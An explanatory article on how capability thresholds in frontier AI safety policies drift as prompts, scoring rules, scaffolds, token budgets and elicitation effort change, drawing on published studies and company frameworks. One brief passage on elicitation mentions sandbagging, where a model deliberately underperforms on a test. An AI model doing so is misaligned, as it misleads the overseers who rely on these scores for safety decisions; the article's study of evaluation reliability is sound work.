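# How AI Evaluation Thresholds Drift with Testing and Deployment Conditions

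## What is an evaluation threshold, and what does it mean for one to drift?

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do. It consists of a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for running the model on them, and a rule for scoring the results. Companies that train the most capable models use evaluations to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards and whether they can release it. An evaluation threshold is the level at which those decisions change.

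A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or regulator has said that something must change. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier AI models, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to set measurable risk tiers based on what models can do.

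But a developer can measure a model's ability only indirectly, through a score that depends on the wording of the prompt, the software around the model, the computing power it may use and the version of the test. If any of these changes while the threshold score in the policy stays the same, that score may no longer correspond to the ability the developer chose it to represent. People call this drift, but they use the word for several different things.

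### From a feared harm to a number

The chain starts with a threat scenario, an account of how a model could contribute to a severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In one of the company's scenarios, models automate cyberattacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

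The developer derives a capability threshold from the scenario and usually states it in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The developer then needs an indirect test of this ability, since it can't reasonably have the model attack real companies. OpenAI uses automated tests, which it describes as measuring proxies.

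An alert threshold is the score on a particular test, under stated test conditions, at which a developer begins to act. OpenAI's "indicative thresholds" are an example. OpenAI fixes them in advance as levels of performance on its tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Developers normally set the alert threshold below the score that would correspond to the capability threshold itself, as Google does in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The distance between the two scores is called the margin.

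At OpenAI, a score above the threshold prompts a review but does not decide the outcome by itself. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reads the results and can ask for slower, more expensive evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies. This caution is reasonable because the stand-in test may measure the risk of harm only very indirectly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests that measure such risks more or less directly. If experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making a biological weapon, a developer can test whether the model supplies that skill. The developer can also have novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. The simulation provides better evidence but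 takes far longer.

A stand-in test can also give stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, while a pass does not prove that it has. A model may solve every practice exercise and still fail against a defended network. But a low score rules out the ability only if the testers got the model to show what it can do, and much of the trouble with thresholds comes from that condition.

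Many policies don't set a numerical threshold. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, 25% for how far it defined its thresholds quantitatively, and added that thresholds should map to the tests a company actually runs. Wording such as "significantly help" cannot drift the way a score can, but somebody at the company still has to decide which test result counts as significant help. An outsider can't check whether that person would have decided the same way a year earlier.

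### Each link depends on conditions

A threat scenario involves a particular attacker with particular tools. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises industry thresholds for often failing to specify whether the developer is judging the model alone or the model as used by a certain kind of user. A model that makes an expert much faster may do little for a novice, so the same model can be above the threshold under one interpretation and below it under another.

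The capability threshold has conditions too. OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity refers in part to a "tool-augmented" model that works without human intervention, so testing the model without tools would not measure the capability the level describes.

The test conditions are everything the tester fixes when taking a score: the prompt, answer format, tools, number of attempts, scoring method, model version, scaffold and token budget. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, several steps or several copies of itself. A token budget is the amount of text, including its own reasoning, that the model may read and write while it attempts a task. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, by adjusting any of these conditions or by training it further. OpenAI aims to test with its highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available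 at the time and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because a determined attacker might draw out the same capabilities.

Conditions can matter a great deal even for perplexity, which looks like a plain property of the model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes it, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for capability thresholds shared between developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to the TechCrunch report summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ considerably in what they can do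 when allowed to reason step by step. The published values also come from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

### A worked example: the 100-task cyber test

Suppose a developer has a cyber test of 100 tasks, each scored pass or fail. The developer's experts have concluded that a model has reached the capability threshold if it solves 60 tasks under the strongest conditions they foresee in deployment, which include a good scaffold, a large token budget and repeated attempts.

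Testing every new model in that way is slow and expensive. So the developer tests with one prompt and a modest token budget.

A score of 60 looks too high as the threshold for action on this cheaper version, because a model that scores well under 60 with a single prompt and a small budget might still reach 60 when a patient user works with it. How much lower the threshold should be is harder to determine, and depends on quantities the developer has not yet measured.

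### Three things called drift

*The model's use changes.* Six months after the developer tests and releases its model, customers may be running it inside a much better scaffold. Repeating the test would give the same score, because neither the model nor the test has changed. But the score describes the model under test conditions, which no longer match the conditions of its use. OpenAI allows for this by bringing a model back under its framework when its deployment conditions change significantly, for example when the company lets customers train it further or releases its weights (the numbers that make up the model). It also regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, since scaffolds and prompting techniques keep improving after the test.

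*The test changes.* Suppose the developer replaces twenty tasks that had become too easy with twenty harder ones. A model that used to solve 60 tasks now solves 52, though its ability hasn't changed. This is measurement drift, a change over time in the score a test gives for the same underlying ability. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) borrows a strict rule from metrology, the science of measurement, under which any change to the measurement procedure creates a new instrument. Under that rule, the threshold of 60 applied only to the old test, and the developer has to recalibrate by finding which score on the new test corresponds to the capability threshold.

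AI developers routinely change their tests. A Frontier Model Forum report describes how they create harder variants once a test no longer distinguishes between advanced models. It also describes a common shortcut in which a developer clears a new model because it scores consistently lower than an older model the developer had already judged safe. That comparison is useful only if both models took the same test under the same conditions.

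*The world changes.* The model, its use and the test stay the same, and solving 60 tasks still indicates the same ability, but that ability can now do more or less harm. A model that solves 60 tasks is less dangerous than it used to be if defenders have fixed the kind of weakness the tasks involve, and more dangerous if hospitals and power companies have moved onto software with that weakness.

Part of this problem comes from the choice of baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps people trying to make biological and chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google measures uplift from misuse against a world without generative AI. Other developers measure the risk a new model adds beyond that of models already on the market. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* objects that this raises the baseline with every release, so each model seems to add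 little risk and intolerable risks come to seem normal. The objection is strong. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it doesn't show how well defended the world is today, and a developer who uses one still has to revisit the threat scenario from time to time.

Distinguishing the three matters because their remedies differ. If users have a better scaffold, new elicitation is needed, and a revised test requires recalibration, but neither remedy helps if the threat scenario is out of date.

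A deliberate change to a threshold differs from drift because someone decides to make it at a particular time, usually for a stated reason. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It may do so only if overall risk does not meaningfully rise, it announces the change, and its own safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the whole framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds in it. OpenAI's proposal for shared standards also includes limits that "can evolve" as it and others gain confidence in safety techniques. People can debate whether such changes are wise or self-serving, but drift involves no decision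 for them to debate. The distinction can blur when a developer switches to a harder test and keeps the same numerical cutoff, which raises the threshold whether or not anyone meant to.

### Random and systematic error

Even when test conditions stay the same, a score is only an estimate. The same model may solve 57 of 100 tasks on one run and 62 of the same tasks on the next, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The choice of tasks adds more variation, since another hundred of the same kind would be slightly easier or harder for the model. Random errors like these fall on both sides of the true value and shrink when measurements are averaged.

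The usual measure of their size is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. For a test of *n* independent tasks on which a model succeeds with probability *p*, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 95% of such estimates fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, and reducing it to half a percentage point would take 10,000 tasks.

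Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out these methods for language models, but they can be misapplied. A developer with only 100 tasks may run each one ten times and treat the results as 1,000 independent observations, which gives an apparent standard error of 1.6 points. But if the model always solves some tasks and always fails the rest, the repeats add no information about how it would do on other tasks of the kind, and the correct standard error is still 5 points. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for such calculations, cites Miller for the finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. It also re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

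Random error alone would make 60 a poor alert threshold. Even if the developer tested under the strongest conditions, a model with a true success rate of exactly 60% would score below 60 nearly half the time.

Systematic error pushes in one direction, and averaging leaves it untouched. The developer's single prompt and modest token budget are a source of it, because they hold the score down on every run. The score that the developer sees is

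observed score = score under the strongest conditions − shortfall + random error

More runs and more tasks shrink the last term but not the shortfall. After a thousand runs, the developer would know very precisely what the model does with one prompt and a small budget, but the evaluation was meant to answer a different question. The narrow error bars might even do harm by making a misleading number look reliable.

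The developer could add the shortfall back if it were known and the same for every model. But measuring it requires running the expensive test on at least some models, and a model released next year may gain more from a good scaffold than this year's did. Metrologists also hold that the true value of a quantity is unknowable in practice, as Welty and colleagues stress, so a tester can only compare one instrument with a better one.

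### Two ways to be wrong

If an alert threshold is too high, the developer fails to notice that a model has the dangerous ability and releases it with safeguards designed for a weaker one. If the developer has also published the weights, it cannot take them back. If the threshold is too low, the developer restricts a model needlessly. Customers have to wait for the model, defenders cannot use it to find their own weaknesses, and the company pays for unnecessary protection. Google cites the harm to innovation as a reason not to demand the highest security for every dangerous capability.

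OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged models that have crossed the capability threshold, and recall is the share of models past that threshold that the test flags. Lowering the alert threshold on a given test generally raises recall but lowers precision, so improving both requires a better test.

OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026 with Astra, a model still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) makes clear that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification. OpenAI still paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter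 security requirements, accepting a certain and immediate loss to avoid a possible, much larger one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the same practice more generally, stating that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it.

Applied without limit, that habit would restrict nearly every capable model, since no test can rule out everything. In the 100-task example, an alert threshold of 10 would almost never miss a model that crosses the line, but it would flag many harmless ones. A threshold of 60 would let through models that a patient user could push over the line. The right number is somewhere in between, and it depends on how much testing with one prompt and a small budget understates the model's ability, and on how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm.

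## How far do prompt wording, answer format and scaffolding move a score?

The developer with the 100-task cyber test used a single prompt. A different wording of the same request, another way of reading the answers, or another scaffold might have changed the score. Researchers have measured these shifts for several years, mostly on multiple-choice tests, which are cheap to run repeatedly. The shifts they found range from a fraction of a point to more than 70 points, and much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the answers.

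### Prompt wording and the scoring rule

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, moved by up to 76 points. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training in following instructions did not remove the effect. The formats that suited one model also did not reliably suit another, which matters more for thresholds than the 76 points. If a format lowered every model's score by ten points, a developer could standardise on it and lower the threshold by ten, but no single correction works when the loss differs between models.

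Two years later, Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that most of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many earlier studies had scored multiple-choice questions by log-likelihood, which means calculating which option the model rates as the most probable continuation instead of reading an answer it writes. Others had used a program that marks a correct answer wrong unless it appears in one fixed form. Hua and colleagues replaced both methods with a judge, a second language model that sees the question, the correct answer and the response, and decides whether the response is right. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. For Gemma 2, a small Google model, the standard deviation of its scores across templates on one set of science questions fell from 28 points to half a point.

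People also marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. The other answers changed between right and wrong depending on the template, but these changes largely cancelled out in the average score. They would cancel out less well in a test with twenty tasks.

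*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives an example of how a scoring rule can make scores seem more sensitive to prompt wording than they are. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the choice of prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth prompt lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off before reaching an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%.

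In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) ran 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups, all in ordinary use among evaluators. One model scored 31% under one set-up and 89% under another. The scoring method had the largest effect, as Hua and colleagues would expect. Average accuracy is about 75% under the standard set-up, but it falls to 31% if models get credit only for questions they answer correctly under both scoring methods. It falls to 40% if they must answer correctly under every prompt format, and to 60% if they must do so under every ordering of the options. Formats and orderings therefore matter too, although some of the lost credit may be answers that Parupudi's program failed to extract from the generated text.

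Those were open models, but *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in frontier models. Typos, stray spaces and similar noise lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score over six benchmarks by up to 6.5 points, and GPT-5's by up to 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude's score by at most 0.4 points but GPT-5's by as much as 5.7, with GPT-5's reasoning set to the minimum. Prompt variants accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. That is an upper bound, because the study ran each variant once and could not separate the effect of the prompt from ordinary randomness.

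On this evidence, rewording a prompt without adding errors usually changes a current model's average score very little, noisy text such as typos lowers it by several points, and a bad scoring rule can lower it by tens of points. In a test of dangerous ability, the scoring rule matters most, and the developer controls it completely. Typos matter least because a determined user can correct them.

Scores can still vary when a model does the judging. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same accuracies from two different judges, but those judges had an answer key. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, judges must decide without a key whether a response is unsafe. Messing traced 43.8% of the variance in the average score there to differences between three judges, and another 16.7% to their disagreements over particular items. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% on its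 own, but another 12.4% because it affected the judges differently. *JudgeSense* (2026) adds that a judge can agree with people on average and still change its verdict on individual items. In a very small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent instructions on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

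Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked the same question about safety tests instead of capability tests, and added scaffolds. The study covers six models as of February 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Its four benchmarks test whether a model shows social bias (BBQ), repeats common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophantically sides with an opinion the user has expressed, and refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest with OR-Bench). Gringras pre-registered the main experiment, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and analysed 60,112 scored responses.

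Gringras discarded 2,000 sycophancy responses labeled Gemini 3 Pro because they came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. This lowered the total and left five models in the sycophancy results. Model version is one of the test conditions, and it changed during the study.

A smaller experiment tested five models on 220 questions in two formats, multiple choice and open-ended. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers.

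| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ (bias) | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones raises measured safety by about 5 to 20 points and lowers measured knowledge on MMLU by 9. If the MMLU result carried over to a test of dangerous biological knowledge, switching to open-ended questions would lower scores by about nine points with no change in what the models know, and the old alert threshold would be too high. The size of the change also depends on the model. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 gained 2.9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 32.9, so GPT-5.2 came first in the multiple-choice format and Claude came first in the open-ended one.

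These gaps don't isolate the effect of the format. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, perhaps too leniently. Another language model audited 30 open-ended bias answers and found no lenient judgments, but no person has re-marked the answers blind. Some MMLU questions also refer to the answer options, which makes them unfair when the options aren't shown. Removing three such questions narrowed the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the direct calls.

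Scoring errors alone can move a score just as much. In a side test of commercial agent software, Gringras found that the scoring program had mistaken the pronoun "I" for an answer letter. Correcting the error reduced the gap between two products from 48 points to 15. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers. Scoring its last stated answer instead of its first raised its score on the bias test from 76.7% to 93.0% in one condition, although the text was identical.

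### How map-reduce loses the answer options

In the main experiment each model answered the same questions in four ways. The baseline was a direct call, with one prompt and one response. ReAct is a loop in which the model reasons, may use a tool, and reads the result before it continues. Its tools here were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once. Map-reduce, a common design in business systems, divides the work:

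1. The model receives the whole question, including the answer options, and writes several sub-questions.
2. The scaffold sends each sub-question to a separate call, known as a worker, which doesn't see the original question.
3. Each worker answers its sub-question.
4. A final call receives the original question and its options together with the workers' answers, and chooses an option.

The model seldom copies the answer options into the sub-questions, so they are lost at the first step. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of which began with a question that contained option labels. The labels reached the first worker in none of the 150 runs, the second worker in 3 of 148 and the third in 5 of 125. The workers therefore usually answer an open-ended question, and the final call has to fit their answers to options they were not given.

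Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct calls and 68.6% with map-reduce. That drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) means about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average by 0.8 points, less than the 2 points that Gringras had set in advance as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision.

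Gringras tested the explanation by putting the options back into every worker's prompt on 200 questions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, between 40% and 66% for DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2, and none for Llama 4. Missing options seem to explain much of the drop in some models, although the repaired prompt also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped by itself.

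A scaffold's name isn't enough to tell whether it drops the answer options. In the map-reduce design from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such systems, the workers see the original question. On 50 bias questions with DeepSeek, that design lowered the score by 4 points, and the version in this study lowered it by 28. A developer who records the test condition only as "map-reduce" has left out details that another tester would need to reproduce the score.

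Nobody knows yet how far these results apply to dangerous capabilities. The study used bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal as stand-ins for safety, and tested none of the abilities for which developers set capability thresholds. The scaffolds were basic and had no web search, and a configuration error halved the planned output limit for the scaffolded runs. Part of Claude's drop in score came from answers that the scoring program could not read and counted as unsafe. Excluding those answers reduces its drop on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

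The study also has an unusual conflict of interest because Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without that model, the map-reduce drop shrinks to 5.6 points, and the small effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are no longer statistically significant. The main finding still holds, but someone needs to replicate it with independently written software.

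### One threshold applied to two models

An average can stay within 2 points while scores on some types of question change much more. The multi-agent scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions that come with a passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose slightly on questions where the right answer is that the passage doesn't say. The scaffold's critic may have made the models too cautious.

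The sycophancy test is the starkest case, because map-reduce moved two models in opposite directions on the same items. The share of answers that resist the user's opinion fell 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and rose 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0% to 29.8%. Across all five models, the share rose by only 0.4 points. With about 500 items per score, the standard error is roughly 2 points, so chance can't explain the shifts in Claude and Llama. One possible cause is that Claude's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions on half of the items, and Llama's on only a quarter. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, so the explanation still needs to be tested.

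Higher scores are safer on this test, so a score below the alert threshold triggers action. Suppose a developer wants models to resist at least 40% of the time inside map-reduce but tests them with direct calls. The developer infers from the pooled figure that the scaffold makes no difference and so sets the threshold at 40%. Claude passes with 49.0% but resists only 32.2% of the time inside map-reduce. If the developer instead required 25% and set the threshold there, Llama 4 would fail with 11.0%, even though it would meet the requirement inside map-reduce with 29.8%.

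Adding a margin to a single threshold doesn't solve the problem. If each model's shift were the same at every score level, a score of 40% inside map-reduce would correspond to a direct score of 56.8% for Claude (40 + 16.8) and 21.2% for Llama 4 (40 − 18.8), a gap of 35.6 points. A direct-score floor of 56.8% would catch models that behave like Claude, but it would also flag a model that scores 45% directly and gains as much from the scaffold as Llama 4 does, even though that model would score 63.8% inside map-reduce. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each model in each configuration, and it is hard to see an alternative for this property.

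### Variance components and generalizability

Researchers who test many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark can divide the total variation in results by cause, into what are called variance components. Gringras attributes 15.1% of the variation to the benchmark, 1.5% to the model and 0.5% to the scaffold. Most of the rest is variation between questions, which is always large when each outcome is either safe or unsafe.

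The 0.5% reflects only a scaffold's average effect, in which gains for one model cancel losses for another, so a developer who relies on it could easily ignore scaffolds by mistake. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst of the four configurations were 47.5 points apart. The large share for benchmarks is not very surprising, since they measure different things and differ greatly in difficulty.

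A related quantity is the generalizability coefficient, G. Psychologists developed it to find out how far people's test results would hold up with other examiners or other questions. Applied to AI models, it estimates how well their relative positions would hold up with other scaffolds and other benchmarks of the same kind:

G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

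The error variance comes from changes in the models' relative positions when the scaffold or benchmark changes. It shrinks as the tester averages over more scaffolds and benchmarks. G is 1 if the models always keep their relative positions and 0 if the differences between their averages are entirely due to the choice of scaffolds and benchmarks.

Gringras obtained G = 0.251. The estimated variance between models was about 0.00069, which implies an error variance of about 0.0021. In standard deviations, the models' underlying averages differ by about 2.6 points, and the choice of scaffolds and benchmarks adds an error of about 4.5 points. A typical gap between two models' combined scores therefore reflects the choice of scaffolds and benchmarks more than differences between the models.

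But the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score could carry no general information about which model is safer, or it could be quite a good guide. The interval is wide partly because the calculation included only five models. The estimate is also unstable, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy test and to 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini's incomplete data. Gringras projects that even eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise G only to 0.51. The study gives a developer who relies on a combined safety score for a release decision no evidence that another reasonable set of tests would have led to the same decision, though it doesn't prove that such scores are useless.

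A threshold also requires stable scores, not just a stable ranking. If a scaffold lowered every model's score by ten points, the ranking and G would not change, but any model less than ten points above the threshold would fall below it.

Messing uses the same kind of analysis to work out how precise a planned test will be. With *N* tasks, *V* prompts and *M* judges, and leaving out the terms for their interactions, the variance of the final score is roughly

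σ²(tasks)/*N* + σ²(prompts)/*V* + σ²(judges)/*M*

Adding tasks reduces only the first term. In two applications, standard errors that left out variation from prompts and judges were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, ordinary 95% intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches, less often than with 100. This happened because more data narrowed the interval around the result of one particular prompt and judge.

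When models use tools to carry out test tasks, the scaffold adds a similar error term. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models under six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The effect of pairing a particular model with a particular scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. In the 100-task cyber test, combining this with the 5 points of random error gives √(5² + 3.5²) ≈ 6.1 points. With 400 tasks the total is still 4.3 points, and adding more tasks cannot bring it below 3.5 points if the developer uses only one scaffold.

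Errors of this size weaken the case for clearing a new model because it scores below an older one. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench separated four pairs of neighbouring models, but Messing's wider intervals separated none. Parupudi found that questions whose outcome changed with the set-up accounted for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbouring models. One model ranked eleventh of twelve under the standard set-up and first under another.

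### Mean, worst case or deployed configuration

The obvious remedy is to run the test under several prompts, which need not be very expensive. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies tasks, prompts and judges together, so the developer can see where the variation comes from and spend the budget there. For AILuminate, moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original setup and reduce the error by only another 5%. The prompts should all make the same request and ask for the same form of answer, because changing the answer format creates a different test that needs its own threshold. The developer can then publish the spread of scores alongside the average.

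The developer still has to choose which number to compare with the threshold. The mean over prompts describes what ordinary users will experience, and it suits harms that build up over many conversations, such as bias. It's a poor choice for misuse. If ten prompts give scores between 40 and 58 on the cyber test, with a mean of 48, an attacker needs only the one that gives 58, so for dangerous capabilities the developer should compare the highest score with the threshold.

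The highest score, however, rises with the number of prompts tried, even when all of them are equally good. If scores differ between prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 5 prompts will average about 3.5 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 7.5 points above it. The developer has to fix the number of prompts in advance, and should rerun the best prompt on fresh tasks to see how much of its lead was luck.

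Fixing the rule in advance also prevents the developer from choosing a convenient result. Messing cites Llama 4, which had 27 private variants tested on Chatbot Arena before launch, with only the best result made public. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a company that wants to stay below its alert threshold has the opposite incentive, to report the score from its least effective prompt.

If a product has a fixed scaffold and fixed instructions, the developer can test that exact configuration. This is the best choice for properties like sycophancy, where the same scaffold helped one model and harmed another. But customers who buy access to a model will put it into scaffolds that don't exist yet, which the developer can't test in advance. For those uses, the developer has to rely on the highest score it can get from the model, which depends on how much effort and computing it is willing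 to put in.

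## How far do elicitation effort and computing budget move a score?

A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do, as long as its successes are genuine, because a failure shows only that the model failed with the prompt, tools and amount of computing the tester used. Some successes aren't genuine, since a model can guess an answer or recall a solution posted online before its training. Apart from those cases, a tester who puts in more effort will usually find more ability.

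A tester can raise a model's score by writing better instructions, giving it tools such as a command line, allowing it more tokens or attempts, telling it when an answer is wrong, or training it further. People call these methods post-training enhancements because they improve a model that already exists. Sometimes they raise a score as much as a new model would. *We need a science of evals* recounts that in 2023 a Microsoft prompting technique called Medprompt set a new record on MMLU, narrowly ahead of Google's Gemini Ultra.

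Elicitation effort also includes getting past refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string. Each model attempted every challenge three times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%, so it succeeded on all 11 of the others. Those 11 may have been easy, but the 9.4% score reflects the model's refusals more than its hacking skill.

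OpenAI tests a version of its model that rarely refuses, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a common good practice. The Forum adds that developers may also train that version further in the dangerous skill being tested. Developers also have to check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

### Gains beyond the usual token budget

The best measurements of what extra computing adds come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets mostly ten to a thousand times the usual ones. Inference compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, rather than the computing used to train it.

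Six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, took the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. All of them ran in the same simple scaffold, a ReAct loop. When a conversation reached 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if a second model judged that it had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. Each model ran each task ten times. The software reported whether each answer was correct in five of those runs, and confirmed only that the answer had been saved in the other five.

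The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the study's budget. The budgets rose by very different factors, so the last column shows each gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
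| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench was only 1.3 points, but the budget there rose by just 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is nearly as large as on FrontierMath. The usual budgets for Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro are also the top of a range. Some published tests of Terminal-Bench stop at the equivalent of about 930,000 tokens, and a tester who stopped there would miss more than 1.3 points. HealthBench is the only one of the five benchmarks where extra tokens hardly changed any model's score, at least in this scaffold.

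The gains varied widely between models, with a spread of 11.0 points around the average of 11.7 on FrontierMath and 10.4 around 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam. As with prompt formats, no single correction would fit every model. The FrontierMath gain is the least reliable of these measurements because the study used only twelve of the benchmark's problems, so each one is worth 8.3 points.

For dangerous capabilities, the two cyber tests matter most. In the first, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit, so even this budget, far larger than most testers allow, was too small to show the most they could do. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models that attempted it were still improving at the end.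 The Institute had collected these results earlier, under a similar but not identical procedure.

### More attempts, with and without feedback

Letting a model submit again after its first answer raised scores on all five of the other benchmarks. The gain was 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. A longer run allows more answers, so these gains overlap with those from larger budgets, and a tester can't add the two together.

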